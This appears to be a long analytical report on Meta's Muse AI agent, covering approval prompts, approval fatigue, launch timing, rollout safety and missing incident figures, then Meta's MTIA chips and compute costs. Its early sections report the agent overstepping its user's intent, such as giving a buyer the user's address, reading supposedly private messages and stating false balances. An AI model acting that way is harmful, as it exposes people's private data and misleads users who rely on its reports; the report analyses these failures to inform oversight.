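If the bank balances were a leak, approval would not help, because the person whose balances were exposed would never see a request. By the time the fisherman noticed them in his chat, the information would already be out. Only better separation between accounts could prevent that. Approval would not prevent hallucinations either, because Muse can tell the user something false without asking to do anything. Meta would have to train the model to hallucinate less or check its messages against the user's real data.

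Asking the user for approval is most useful when Muse has misread an instruction. Robb wanted to sell something, and Muse apparently took that to include inviting the buyer to his home. A request such as "Give this buyer your address and tell them to come at six?" would have exposed the misunderstanding at once, but "Continue with the sale?" probably would not have, even though it technically covers the same action.

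So the wording and timing of a permission request matter as much as whether Muse makes one. In the Signal case, users had apparently agreed to something during setup, days or weeks before Muse read a particular message. If Muse had asked again just before reading it, and had named the app, the employee would have had a real choice.

### Approval fatigue

Making Muse ask for approval more often may do little to prevent failures like Robb's if users approve requests reflexively, as Meta's executives described to Axios. This problem, usually called approval fatigue, also affects other prompts, such as cookie banners and security warnings.

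A rough example shows why even sensible people stop reading approval requests. Suppose Muse asks for ten approvals a day and one request in 200 contains a mistake. A user who spends ten seconds checking each request will find a mistake about every 20 days, after about 33 minutes of reading. That time is well spent if the mistake would have sent a stranger to their door, but perhaps not if it would have ordered the wrong brand of pasta.

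If Meta made Muse ten times more reliable, a user would have to read for about five and a half hours, spread over 200 days, to catch one mistake, and almost nobody would keep that up. As the agent improves, people have less reason to pay attention, so the mistakes that remain are more likely to get through. Wang wants users to give Muse bigger tasks as they come to trust it, so the stakes will probably rise while users are checking less.

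Meta's solution is for Muse to ask users only about the more sensitive actions, which can work better than asking about everything. For example, suppose users would catch 30% of harmful mistakes if Muse asked about every action, but 90% of the harmful mistakes among sensitive actions if it asked only about those. Asking only about sensitive actions would then be safer as long as Meta's list of them covered more than a third of all harmful mistakes. If the list covered 60%, users would catch 54% of all harmful mistakes.

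The hard part is deciding which actions belong on the list. Sending a message to a buyer looks routine, and this one was sensitive only because it contained an address. Each new feature and connected app requires Meta to make more of these decisions. Narrow permissions help people who can foresee what might go wrong, but Robb apparently didn't foresee this problem.

Meta could measure whether its approach works by tracking how quickly users approve requests and what share they refuse. If people approve most requests in under a second, they aren't reading them. A refusal rate that fell faster than Muse's error rate would also suggest that people were checking less carefully. Meta has published neither figure.

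### Did Meta launch too early?

In September Zuckerberg cited Meta's decision to delay Muse for months for safety work as an example of how a company should behave, and stressed that Meta had not waited for competitors to do the same. "We just did it as part of our day-to-day work," he wrote, as Business Times reported.

On 9 October, The New York Times gave a less flattering account of the August meeting about Instinct that ended the delay. According to its three sources, Zuckerberg told Wang and Nat Friedman, who leads Meta's AI products, that Muse could be released despite the risks. Two of the sources said Wang and Friedman knew about safety problems from recent tests, including the changed password.

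A Meta spokesperson denied that Instinct had changed the company's plans and said the delays had helped make sure everything was perfect, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *Zuckerberg ignorou riscos de segurança para acelerar lançamento do Muse, diz jornal* (2026). But Meta itself expects Muse to make mistakes.

The disagreement is partly about motive, which outsiders can't verify. It is more useful to ask whether Meta fixed the known problems between the August meeting and the launch on 8 September. Tests are meant to find dangerous faults, so the story is rather reassuring if Meta fixed the password problem and then tested Muse again. If it launched Muse with the fault still there, Zuckerberg accepted a risk on behalf of users who didn't know about it. Neither version is confirmed, and Meta's denial doesn't address whether the fault was fixed before launch.

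The length of the delay doesn't show how safe Muse is either. DoNews reported that no model before Muse Spark 1.3 met all of the team's launch standards. Much of the summer's testing was therefore probably on earlier models, and a safety result for one version doesn't automatically apply to the next.

Meta had a commercial reason to hurry. OpenAI announced its own agent, Dots, three weeks after Muse came out, so Meta would have lost its lead if it had delayed Muse another month. The analyst Avi Greengart told the Times that the most interesting thing about Muse was that Meta was first.

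Zuckerberg argues more broadly that competition makes AI safer, because "people won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them". That holds for failures that users can see. A person whose agent books the wrong hotel may well switch agents. But someone whose bank balance appears in a stranger's chat may never find out, and so has no reason to switch. If the Times is right about the August meeting, competition can also make AI less safe.

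He added that companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. But Paul reported that Muse's terms of service hold users responsible for what the agent does. Courts and regulators may not let Meta shift responsibility to users, and Montana's investigation could be an early test. Liability also applies mainly after harm has occurred, and it can take months or years for a company to pay.

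Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed that the leading labs coordinate so that safety work can keep up with what their systems can do. His proposal concerns powerful models in general rather than shopping agents, but the account of the August meeting illustrates the problem he has in mind. A company that would prefer to wait may feel unable to if its rival doesn't. But coordination among the biggest labs might not have helped here, since the rival was a small startup.

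### Do frequent releases make Muse safer?

Frequent releases can make Muse safer by shortening the time between finding a fault and fixing it. Meta can often fix faults on its own servers, without an app update. Roberts cited continuous updates as one way Meta improves its protections.

Public use also reveals rare faults that a small team would miss. Suppose a fault occurs once in every 10,000 days of use. Testers would need about 30,000 days of combined use to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A team of 200 people using Muse every day would take five months to reach that total, while Muse's roughly 2.5 million daily users would take under 20 minutes.

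But those users aren't testers, and some of them get hurt. At that rate the fault would affect about 250 people a day. It would affect about 1,750 people if Meta took a week to repair it, and 10,500 if the repair had to wait six weeks for a release. Frequent releases do help once a fault is public, as long as Meta uses them for repairs as well as features.

A staged rollout gets most of the benefit while exposing far fewer people to the fault. If Meta first gave a feature to 1% of its daily users, or 25,000 people, they would produce 30,000 days of use in a little over a day. About three of them would run into the fault, compared with 250 people a day in a full release. However, somebody has to recognise and report the problem, and Meta has to wait for those reports before giving the feature to more people. A promise to ship something every week makes it tempting to expand sooner.

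Another argument against weekly features is that they can interact. With 20 features and connected apps, there are 190 pairs that could affect each other, and every addition creates at least 20 more. Testing each one by itself would not reveal problems caused by these interactions. The Signal case looks like an example. Reading notifications and reminding people to answer messages are both useful, but together they produced a reminder about a conversation the user thought was private.

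Meta can correct a false balance in the next message, but it can't undo the disclosure of an address to a buyer. It could therefore reasonably release a new voice or a recipe tool every week while first putting any feature that discloses personal information, spends money or reads messages through a longer trial. It is unconfirmed whether Meta has such a rule. Phone calls did have a longer trial, of about eight weeks, although the use of contractors shows that a trial can itself raise privacy questions.

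### The figures Meta has not published

The most important missing figure is the number of serious incidents per user, or preferably per task. "Isolated incidents" could describe almost any number of cases for a product with 11.2 million accounts. Suppose that 10,000 Meta employees used Muse and 24 of them reported an unwanted action. At the same rate, about 27,000 users would have been affected. If the 24 reports came from 40,000 employees instead, the estimate would be fewer than 7,000.

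Neither number is a good estimate of the real one. Reuters reviewed a selection of posts, employees may report problems far more readily than ordinary users, and some of the posts probably described harmless inventions. But the calculation shows that a failure can be rare among Meta's staff and still affect thousands of people elsewhere.

A useful report from Meta would distinguish between real disclosures of someone else's data, hallucinations, and actions that users say they didn't authorise. It would also give the time from first complaint to repair. Monthly figures would let outsiders see whether Muse was becoming safer per task as it grew. A falling rate wouldn't necessarily mean fewer victims, since the number of users could grow faster than the rate fell.

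Outside checks would make such figures easier to believe. Zuckerberg calls third-party testing "industry best practice" and says Meta Superintelligence Labs already uses it "in several areas". It is unconfirmed whether Muse itself, as opposed to the models it runs on, is one of those areas. Britain's data protection regulator has arranged to monitor the agent there, and Knudsen's demand could bring out internal records in the United States, but neither guarantees that the public will see the figures.

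## What are Meta's plans for its own MTIA chips?

Meta plans to put two new AI chips into its data centres in 2027, MTIA 450 in the first half of the year and MTIA 500 at the end. MTIA stands for Meta Training and Inference Accelerator. Training builds a model from data, and inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Meta has designed both chips mainly for inference.

The chip plans that appeared alongside the Muse news in late November probably repeated what Meta had said in September. The fullest account of the September plans is 杨's *Meta自研AI芯片明年上半年部署，旨在降低成本，减少对英伟达依赖*, published on the 15th, which includes both launch dates, the first test results and Meta's commitment to install more than a gigawatt of its own chips within 12 months. No new chip, date or order from late November is confirmed. Meta expected to finish designing MTIA 500 around mid-October, so a November report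 could have added that the design was complete, but this is also unconfirmed.

### Six generations of chip

Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (11 March 2026) sets out the current roadmap, which covers the last four chips in the table. Tom's Hardware's *Meta reveals four new MTIA chips built for AI inference* lists their memory, bandwidth and power, and Rijo's *Explaining MTIA* (2026) describes the two older chips. Bandwidth here means how much data a chip can read from its memory each second. The four newer chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory packaged beside the processor.

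| Chip | Main purpose | Memory | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Power | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 100 | Running ranking and recommendation models | Low-power memory; amount unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | 25 W | Presented in May 2023 |
| MTIA 200 | Running ranking and recommendation models | 128 GB, low-power | Unconfirmed | 90 W | Presented in April 2024 |
| MTIA 300 | Training ranking and recommendation models | 216 GB | 6.1 | 800 W | In production by March 2026 |
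| MTIA 400 (probably "Iris") | General, including generative AI | 288 GB | 9.2 | 1,200 W | Production planned from September 2026 |
| MTIA 450 ("Arke") | Generative AI inference | 288 GB | 18.4 | 1,400 W | First half of 2027 |
| MTIA 500 ("Astrid") | Generative AI inference | 384–512 GB | 27.6 | 1,700 W | End of 2027 |

Reports give different numbers of MTIA generations because they start counting at different points. 杨 calls MTIA 450 the third generation and MTIA 500 the fourth, which is right if MTIA 300 is the first. *Meta to put AI chip into production in September*, a July Reuters report by Paul, Cherney and Nellis, also describes a four-generation project. Including MTIA 100 and MTIA 200 brings the total to six and makes MTIA 450 the fifth.

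The July report describes a chip, code-named Iris, that had completed six weeks of testing without major problems. The report doesn't give its number, but Iris is almost certainly MTIA 400, because MTIA 300 was already in production by March, Meta had no samples of MTIA 450 until September, and its engineers were still designing MTIA 500. Iris was due to go into production in September, but there is no confirmation that it did.

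Meta advertises a 25-fold increase in computing power from MTIA 300 to MTIA 500. That figure compares the MTIA 300 using 8-bit numbers with the MTIA 500 using 4-bit numbers, which take up half the space but are less precise. With 8-bit numbers on both chips, the increase is about eightfold. The larger figure is fair for models that still work well at 4 bits, and Meta has developed its own number formats to help with that. The 4.5-fold increase in bandwidth doesn't depend on the number format.

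In a shorter announcement that month, Meta (2026) said it could release a new chip every six months or less. The dates in the table come close to that pace. If MTIA 300 went into production in March 2026 and MTIA 500 arrives in December 2027, Meta will have released three more chips in 21 months, or one every seven months. MTIA 300 may have gone into production earlier, which would make the average longer. The rest of the industry usually takes one to two years. Meta's dates may have slipped a little. In March it scheduled MTIA 450 for mass deployment in "early 2027", but by September it planned only to start using the chip in the first half of that year.

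### Why Meta designs for inference

Meta's first two chips, MTIA 100 and MTIA 200, were also for inference, but they ran ranking and recommendation models, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements each person sees. These models look up users and items in very large tables, so they need a lot of memory, but it doesn't have to be particularly fast. Rijo says Meta deliberately chose memory that was cheap to run for this reason. Meta has installed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips, which help select posts and advertisements in its apps.

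Training such models is a different problem, and Meta built MTIA 300 for it. Krishnamurthy and Bland (2026) report in *MTIA 300* that the tables can hold more than 99% of a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training. Meta has to spread the tables over hundreds of chips, which then constantly exchange data. On graphics processing units (GPUs), the general-purpose chips that Nvidia and AMD sell for AI, this exchange competes with calculation for the same circuits. MTIA 300 has network connections inside the chip package and 16 separate engines to handle messages. Krishnamurthy and Bland report that calculation slows by less than 0.5% when the chips exchange data at the same time.

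Generative AI, which produces text and images, shifted the bottleneck again. Large language models need fast memory, and more people use them every month. A company trains a model once but runs it for every request, so inference takes a growing share of computing costs as a product becomes popular.

Meta argues that mainstream GPUs are a poor fit for this work because their makers design them for the most demanding job, training large models, and inference on the same hardware wastes much of its computing power. Meta optimised MTIA 450 and MTIA 500 for inference first, but can still use them for other jobs.

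Yee Jiun Song, a vice-president of engineering at Meta, said in September that the company's chips run AI models more efficiently than the ones Nvidia was shipping, because Meta does so much of the engineering itself. That may well be true, since a specialised chip can leave out unnecessary features. But he was comparing a chip due in 2027 with products on sale in 2026, and Nvidia will have newer ones by then.

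### How memory bandwidth limits speed

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the parameters involved from memory. Many models use only some of their parameters, called the active parameters, for any given token.

Suppose a model has 42 billion active parameters, each taking up one byte. A chip serving one request then reads 42 GB for every token. MTIA 450 can read 18,400 GB per second, so its speed can't exceed:

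18,400 ÷ 42 ≈ 438 tokens per second

On the same assumptions, MTIA 400 could reach 219 tokens per second and MTIA 500 could reach 657. More computing power would not raise any of these limits. Each token requires about two arithmetic operations per active parameter, or about 84 billion in all. MTIA 450 can perform 7 quadrillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, enough for about 83,000 tokens per second. An MTIA 450 that served one request at a time would therefore use about half a percent of its computing power.

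Storing the parameters at 4 bits each reduces them to 21 GB and doubles the limit for MTIA 450 to 876 tokens per second. Dividing the model among several chips also makes it faster, because the chips read their shares at the same time. Meta links 72 MTIA 400s in a rack partly for this purpose, although passing results between chips takes time.

Neither method makes inference as efficient as batching, which means serving many requests together. The chip reads the parameters once and uses them to produce a token for each request. If it had nothing else to read, batching 32 requests would yield 32 times as many tokens per second, or about 14,000.

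In practice, it also has to read each request's cache, which is the model's working record of the conversation so far. The table assumes that each cache is 2 GB and that every request uses the same 42 GB of parameters.

| Requests served together | Data read per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 GB | 418 | 418 |
| 8 | 58 GB | 317 | 2,540 |
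| 32 | 106 GB | 174 | 5,550 |
| 100 | 242 GB | 76 | 7,600 |

When the chip handles 32 requests at once instead of one, it produces about 13 times as many tokens for the same electricity and hardware. Each user's speed falls by more than half, to 174 tokens per second, but that is still far faster than anyone reads. The slowdown matters more when an agent has to write thousands of tokens of plans and notes before it replies.

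The gains shrink after that. Going from 32 requests to 100 adds only 37% to the total, and with caches this size the total can never pass 9,200 tokens per second, because the chip would spend almost all its time reading caches. That ceiling is about a ninth of what the chip's computing power would allow. Bandwidth therefore remains the limit even with large batches, and Meta doubled every speed in the table by doubling bandwidth between MTIA 400 and MTIA 450.

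The example is optimistic about the chip's speed. Different requests often use different parts of a model, so a batch of 32 may involve many more than 42 billion parameters. If the chip had to read 200 GB of parameters at each step, the total would fall to about 2,200 tokens per second, or 70 for each user. Batching would still produce about five times as many tokens per second as serving one request at a time.

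Memory is less of a limit when the chip reads a user's question, because it can process all of the question's tokens at once. Calculation becomes the main limit instead. Meta's software can send the reading and the writing to different chips. It can also add a new request to a batch as soon as another finishes, so the chips don't have to wait for the longest answer.

Song described MTIA 450 as Meta's main chip for general inference, rather than for the market in extremely fast responses. In the table's terms, Meta would rather serve large batches at a comfortable speed than serve one user as quickly as possible. After MTIA 500, Meta intends to focus on speed and on how many tasks each chip can complete in a given time, possibly using optical fibre to move data faster.

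### How far along are the chips?

TSMC, the chips' Taiwanese manufacturer, delivered the first 12 samples of MTIA 450 on 1 September. Meta's engineers ran the company's own models on them that day, and measured performance was within 2 to 3% of what their simulations had predicted, 杨 reported. Song saw no obvious flaws in the design but still expected months of debugging and optimisation while TSMC increased its output.

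The chip roughly matches the simulations, so Meta probably won't have to correct the design and wait for new samples. But the result doesn't show how MTIA 450 compares with Nvidia's chips, and 12 samples are too few to tell much about reliability. If 5% of all chips had a hidden defect, for example, there would be a 54% chance that none of the 12 had it.

The schedule looks realistic. Rijo reports that MTIA 200 was in use in 16 data-centre regions less than nine months after Meta received its first samples. Nine months from 1 September 2026 is the beginning of June 2027, just inside the first half of the year. MTIA 450 is much bigger and more complicated, which could slow deployment, but it fits the racks that Meta designed for MTIA 400.

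Meta relies heavily on partners for its chips, although it calls them homegrown. Broadcom, an American chip company, works with Meta on the design, and TSMC manufactures them. Investors have sometimes doubted how long Broadcom will keep the work. In March, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, assured them that the relationship was only getting stronger, Molla reported in *Meta doubles down on custom inference chips after reportedly scrapping training chip*.

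MTIA also depends on memory supply, which is arguably awkward for chips whose main advantage is bandwidth. Paul and colleagues described a shortage of memory chips in July and reported that Meta had signed a long-term supply agreement with Samsung. It is unconfirmed whether the agreement covers the high-bandwidth memory in MTIA.

Meta has committed to deploying more than one gigawatt of its own chips, measured by the electricity they draw, in the 12 months from September. A gigawatt could power about 714,000 MTIA 450s at 1,400 watts each. The real number will be well below that, because ordinary processors, network equipment and cooling need power too, and some of the chips will be MTIA 400s. This commitment is a small part of the 14 gigawatts of total computing capacity that Meta plans for 2027. Song expects the deployment to speed up afterwards, unless the AI market or demand collapses.

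### Why Meta cancelled Olympus

Meta had planned another chip, code-named Olympus and due in 2028 or 2029, that would both train and run AI models. Song disclosed in September that Meta had cancelled it, and gave cost as one of the main reasons. He argued that paying about 30% more for a chip that can do both jobs would be totally unacceptable for a company building several gigawatts of capacity.

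For every $10 billion of inference chips, Meta would pay another $3 billion for capabilities that most of the chips would rarely use. That is large compared with the $8.5 billion that one bank expects MTIA to save Meta in 2027 (Duprey, 2026, *Meta Can Save $8.5 Billion in 2027*).

Song's argument seems right for most of Meta's fleet, though a small number of combined chips, which can do both training and inference, might be worth the extra cost. The best reply to Song is that combined chips could train models instead of sitting idle at night, when people use Muse and Meta's other products less. If an inference chip were busy 70% of the time, a combined chip that cost 30% more would have to be busy 91% of the time to be equally good value. That would be hard to achieve, because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks, and Meta couldn't keep pulling them away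 each morning to answer users.

Others attribute the cancellation to engineering trouble. Molla noted in March that The Information had reported a few weeks earlier that Meta had dropped Olympus after running into design problems. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that the design was too aggressive in its packaging and overall system, and that the software was far from ready. Meta had planned to base Olympus on technology from Rivos, a start-up it had bought, whose designs were closer to Nvidia's GPUs than MTIA is.

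Both explanations could be true, since a difficult design also tends to be expensive. If the 30% is unavoidable when combining the two jobs, Meta has little reason to try again, but if it came from an overambitious design, a simpler chip might cost less.

Meta has changed its chip plans before. According to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, the company gave up on a large rollout of an early inference chip and began a more ambitious chip for both training and inference. As recently as this March, Song expected Meta's focus to widen from inference to training, according to Reuters' *Meta Plans 4 New In-House Chips for Data Center Eco-System* (2026). He may have been thinking of MTIA 300, which trains only ranking and recommendation models. Meta's roadmap also mentions laying the groundwork for training generative AI in future, so ending Olympus doesn't necessarily mean Meta has given up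 on that goal.

### What if the models change first?

Meta's engineers design a chip for the models they expect, but the chip often takes two years to reach production, and by then the models may need something else. Muse Spark and Muse Wonder came out only six months apart. An engineer finalizing a chip design in 2024 could do little more than guess what either model would require.

This has already caused Meta trouble. ThePrint reported that the company acknowledged its first MTIA chip struggled with highly complex models, although it coped with simpler ones. Meta then optimised MTIA 300 for ranking and recommendation, which was the company's main AI workload until generative AI took off.

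Meta builds each chip from chiplets, smaller pieces of silicon for calculation, networking and other connections. Engineers can improve one piece without redesigning the others, which Meta says takes months instead of years. Between MTIA 400 and MTIA 450, for example, they kept the amount of memory the same but doubled its bandwidth and raised the speed of 4-bit calculation by 75%. They also added circuits for attention, the step in which a model weighs the earlier parts of a text to predict what comes next.

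Wang's division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, also gives the chip designers information about what its future models will need, which they use to fine-tune the hardware, according to 杨. This should improve the designers' guesses, though the researchers can't be certain what they will be building in two years either.

MTIA 400, 450 and 500 also use the same chassis, racks and network, so Meta can install a new generation without rebuilding the data centre around it. The newer chips need more electricity, however. A rack of 72 MTIA 400s draws up to 86 kilowatts for the chips alone, while 72 MTIA 500s would draw up to 122, about 40% more. But the MTIA 500s could read three times as much data per second, roughly doubling the bandwidth per kilowatt.

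Modular design shortens the wait but can't remove it. If Meta finished MTIA 500 in October, the design will be about 14 months old when the chip reaches data centres, and Meta will presumably want to use it for several years after that. Some changes in the models during that time would do little harm. Larger versions of today's language models would still benefit from fast memory, and much longer conversations would use MTIA 500's extra capacity. But a new kind of model that didn't rely on attention would leave the circuits Meta added for attention unused.

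Meta's software offers some protection against a bad guess. The chips work with PyTorch, the widely used AI framework that Meta created, and the company says it can run the same production models on GPUs and MTIA without rewriting them. If a future model ran badly on MTIA 500, Meta could move it to GPUs and use the MTIA chips for its ranking models instead. It would lose much of the expected saving, but it could still run the new model if it had kept buying enough GPUs.

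## Does Muse depend on the MTIA chips?

Muse does not depend on MTIA chips today. Its models run on Nvidia's hardware, and its users' virtual machines run on ordinary processors from AMD. Meta will probably use MTIA chips for some of Muse's work in 2027, which could make the agent cheaper to run, but this is unconfirmed.

Muse would depend on the MTIA chips only if Meta couldn't run or expand the agent without them. The chip plans and the Muse news both appeared in late November, but that timing isn't evidence of which hardware Muse uses. Both also draw on Meta's capital budget, but that doesn't make Muse dependent on the chips, because money saved on them could equally help pay for the agent or for smart glasses.

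### What Muse runs on

In an announcement on 26 October, Nvidia described Meta's "Muse models and agents" as products that "leverage NVIDIA's infrastructure". KSL's *Nvidia, Meta deepen AI ties with $3 billion investment deal*, a Reuters report, says more plainly that they run on it. Neither wording excludes other suppliers, and Muse also uses AMD. *Meta Muse runs agents on AMD EPYC Turin hosts with two cores* (Roach, 2026) reports that the virtual machines run on servers with AMD's EPYC Turin processors. Each processor has 128 cores and can work on 256 threads, or streams of instructions, at once.

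The evidence that Muse will run on MTIA chips in the future is indirect but fairly strong. Meta's engineers describe MTIA 450 as the company's main chip for general inference, and Wang's division tells the designers what its future models will need. It would be odd for Meta to build such a chip and not use it for its most important new product. MTIA 400 could handle some of Muse's inference earlier if it went into production in September as planned.

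But MTIA chips could do only part of the job, because they are built for the arithmetic inside AI models and can't replace the processor that runs a Linux computer with a browser.

| Part of Muse | Hardware today | Could MTIA do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Models that plan, write and understand images | Nvidia | Yes, probably from 2027 |
| Models that check for prompt injection | Unconfirmed, probably Nvidia | Yes |
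| Each user's virtual machine | AMD processors | No |
| Users' files and logins | Ordinary storage | No |

### Why an agent needs more computing than a chatbot

A chatbot can often answer a question by running its model once, but an agent runs its model again after every step, with a longer input each time.

Suppose Muse takes 40 steps to plan the Lisbon trip. It starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and calendar entries, and each step adds 2,000 tokens of web pages and notes. If the model rereads everything at every step, it reads 1.76 million tokens, about 350 times as many as a chatbot that reads the starting material once.

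Meta can avoid most of that by keeping the model's cache between steps. The model would then process only 83,000 tokens, which is still about 17 times the chatbot's total. But the cache takes up memory, and Muse may wait hours for its user to approve a hotel. Meta has to either store the cache during that time or recompute it afterward.

The safety checks add to the hardware Muse needs, because other models carry them out. So do the virtual machines, although it is easy to exaggerate how much they need. 财联社's *爆火的Meta Muse，出现算力不足导致的故障* (2026) relays an industry estimate that, if no two users shared any hardware, 100 million users would need 200 million processor cores (about 1.58 million AMD processors), 800 petabytes of memory and 10,000 petabytes of storage.

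Meta won't need nearly that many processors. XenoSpectrum points out that multiplying one machine's specifications by the number of users is misleading, because a user's files stay in place but the machine doesn't run all the time. Suppose a quarter of the 100 million used Muse on a given day, the share Zuckerberg gives for current users, and each machine ran for four hours. If use were spread evenly over the day, about 4.2 million machines would be running at once. With one thread for each virtual processor, a common arrangement in cloud computing, they would fit on about 33,000 AMD processors, roughly a fiftieth of the estimate.

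The real number would be higher because people use Muse more at some hours than others. Storage wouldn't shrink in the same way, since Meta has to keep the files while the machines are off. However, few people will fill 100 gigabytes.

### The September failures

Parts of Muse were working poorly by late September, when it had about 700,000 daily users. The monitoring site SaaSHub listed the service as "Degraded", which means people could reach it but kept reporting faults, most often that it couldn't search. In a stress test, an AI researcher asked Muse to create 120 sub-agents (helpers that each take on part of a task) at once, and it created only 33, according to 华尔街见闻's *还没破百万日活，Meta Muse就频频掉链子* (2026).

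财联社 blames a shortage of computing power outright. 华尔街见闻 reports the same incidents but cautions that they don't prove a shortage, which seems right. Meta may limit how many sub-agents one person can start, for example, or the user's own machine could be the bottleneck. If all 120 sub-agents had to run inside that machine, its 8 gigabytes of memory would leave each with less than 70 megabytes, which is very little for opening web pages. More AI chips would not fix either problem.

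Wang had said on 9 September, a day after the launch, that early use was far above expectations, at about ten times the level in Meta's internal tests. Reports differ on how Meta responded. 财联社 reports that it reset people's token use and added restrictions, while 华尔街见闻 reports that it raised the allowances. Both may be translating the phrase "increased limits", which more naturally means that people could use more. If so, Meta was confident enough in its capacity that day to allow more use.

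The trouble doesn't seem to have continued as a general outage. Outage.Report's *Is Muse down?* (2026), which relies largely on users' complaints, had recorded no incidents by 13 November. It did include scattered reports of disconnections, and one paying subscriber had been locked out since 16 October. Other accounts worked on the same phone and network, so the fault was probably in that account. Such a site can easily miss a partial failure, such as a search tool that works only some of the time.

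By 21 October, Zuckerberg's figures implied about 2.5 million daily users, more than three times the September estimate. The two numbers come from different sources and may not be strictly comparable, but Meta evidently found enough computing capacity to serve many more people within a month, long before MTIA 450 was due.

### What Nvidia is paying for

Nvidia is buying $3 billion of new shares in Meta. The purchase is part of a $97.5 billion share sale, the largest fundraising in Meta's history, which will help pay for AI infrastructure. Nvidia's money isn't specifically for Muse, and Nvidia gets no stake in the agent.

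Meta won't receive all of that at once. It originally planned to raise $95 billion, roughly $35 billion through initial offerings and $60 billion through a later programme, according to TechSpot's *Meta gets $3 billion from Nvidia*. The later programme would begin after a new class of non-voting shares starts trading in early 2027, and its final terms have not been settled.

The technical side of the deal matters more to Muse. Meta and Nvidia will work together to make the models faster and cheaper to train and run. Meta also plans to install more of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems for AI, its Vera processors and its networking equipment. The Vera processors are general-purpose chips that Nvidia is promoting for agents, so they could eventually take over some of the AMD machines' work. Yu (2026) argues in *Nvidia moves beyond GPUs* that agents such as Muse have more complex operating requirements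 than chatbots, which gives Nvidia more to sell.

The companies have also agreed to consider working together on two safety products, OpenShell and Sentry. OpenShell is Nvidia's framework for deploying agents safely, and Sentry monitors what agents do. Sentry is separate from Muse's Sentinel.

TechSpot notes that the investment adds to worries about circular financing, in which chip suppliers fund their own customers. This can make demand look stronger than it is. The worry is more serious for a start-up with little income than for Meta, which would spend $3 billion in about eight days at its 2026 rate of capital spending. Nvidia may have mainly wanted to stay close to a big customer that is developing its own chips.

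AMD and Broadcom had also shown interest in buying shares, with the three companies together taking up to $5 billion. AMD supplies the processors under Muse's virtual machines, and Broadcom helps design MTIA. The shares would let these suppliers gain from Meta's growth whichever chips it ends up using.

### Fourteen gigawatts and $145 billion

Meta is aiming for 14 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2027, up from a little over five in October 2026. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta to put its own AI chip into production in September*, the target came from unnamed sources, and Meta declined to comment when Reuters reported in July that it planned to roughly double its capacity. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, called the expansion "the most aggressive compute ramp we've ever seen".

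Nearly all of the computing power Meta plans to add has to come from other companies' chips. Meta aims to go from five gigawatts to 14, but it has committed to deploying only a little over one gigawatt of MTIA chips in the year from September 2026, about 11% of the nine-gigawatt increase. If the MTIA chips arrived six months late, Meta could miss its target by a gigawatt, but it would still have far more computing power than it has now.

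Muse probably needs only a small share of this. If 2.5 million people a day each used a seventh of the free weekly allowance of 100 million tokens, Meta would have to process about 413 million tokens a second. In the earlier example, an MTIA 450 serving 32 requests processed 5,550 tokens a second. At that rate, Meta would need about 74,000 chips and 104 megawatts, roughly 2% of the capacity it had in October.

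The estimate could easily be several times too low or too high. Larger models, cooling and busy evenings would increase the power needed. It would be reduced because many people use much less than their allowance and reading tokens takes less computing than writing them. Even if Muse needed five times the estimate, it would use only a tenth of Meta's capacity. If Muse ran short of capacity in early 2027, it would probably be because Meta had given the chips to training or advertising, or didn't have the right equipment ready.

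Meta expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, nearly all of it for AI infrastructure. In September the bottom of the range was still $130 billion. Gerut reported that third-quarter spending was nearly double that of a year earlier, which squeezed both profit and free cash flow. Susan Li, the finance chief, told analysts after the second quarter that Meta's plans were "geared towards maximizing 2026 and 2027 capacity".

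The $145 billion is a budget for the whole company, so Muse accounts for only part of it, and only part of the 14 gigawatts is capacity for agents.

### Where the $8.5 billion saving comes from

Bank of America estimated that Meta could save about $8.5 billion in 2027 by using MTIA chips instead of buying other companies' chips. Meta has not forecast this figure itself. According to Duprey, the bank assumed that Meta would deploy five to six gigawatts of its own capacity that year for about $200 billion, that chips would account for 60% of the cost, and that MTIA would be about 40% cheaper than the alternatives.

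Duprey says that multiplying these numbers gives the $8.5 billion, but it doesn't:

$200 billion × 0.6 × 0.4 = $48 billion

That would be the saving if every chip were an MTIA. For the saving to be $8.5 billion, MTIA would have to replace about 18% of the chips by value. Duprey doesn't give the share the bank used, but 18% of five to six gigawatts is 0.9 to 1.1 gigawatts, almost exactly what Meta has committed to deploying, so the bank probably started from that commitment.

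The estimate therefore depends heavily on how many chips Meta installs. At half the planned number, the saving would fall to about $4.3 billion. The estimate also depends on the price difference between custom chips and GPUs. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, says custom chips outperform GPUs at half the cost, which would raise the saving to about $10.6 billion. But Broadcom earns money from those chips, so the bank's 40% is the safer assumption.

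A saving of $8.5 billion is about 4% of the bank's $200 billion figure for Meta's capital spending in 2027. It is about 6% of Meta's 2026 capital spending, but that comparison mixes two years. The 4% is also approximate, since Meta may pay for some of the equipment a year before it starts using it.

The saving would raise profit gradually, because companies spread the cost of such equipment over its useful life. If Meta used the chips for five years, for example, profit would rise by about $1.7 billion a year. Only part of that would come from Muse, since MTIA chips also run other products.

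MTIA also can't provide most of the tenfold efficiency gain that Zuckerberg promised for Muse on the October earnings call. A chip that costs 40% less gives Meta about 1.7 times as much computing for the same money. Even if all of Muse's models ran on MTIA, better models and software would have to deliver a sixfold improvement. That may be realistic, since the latest update to Muse Ember cut the cost of a task by about 43%, slightly more than the bank expects from MTIA.

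### What could change before 2027, and what after

Until MTIA 450 arrives in the first half of 2027, Muse's expansion depends mainly on how many Nvidia chips and ordinary processors Meta gives it. A shortage could delay launches in new countries, since each one adds users who need virtual machines. Meta might also cut the free allowance, limit sub-agents or let tasks run more slowly at busy times. A shortage would especially affect Muse Wonder because it is a larger model, which may be one reason Meta promised it to subscribers first.

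Most weekly features wouldn't be affected. A new connector or payment method takes engineers' time but very little extra computing. Spoken conversations and video analysis need more computing, and Meta could release those to fewer people at first.

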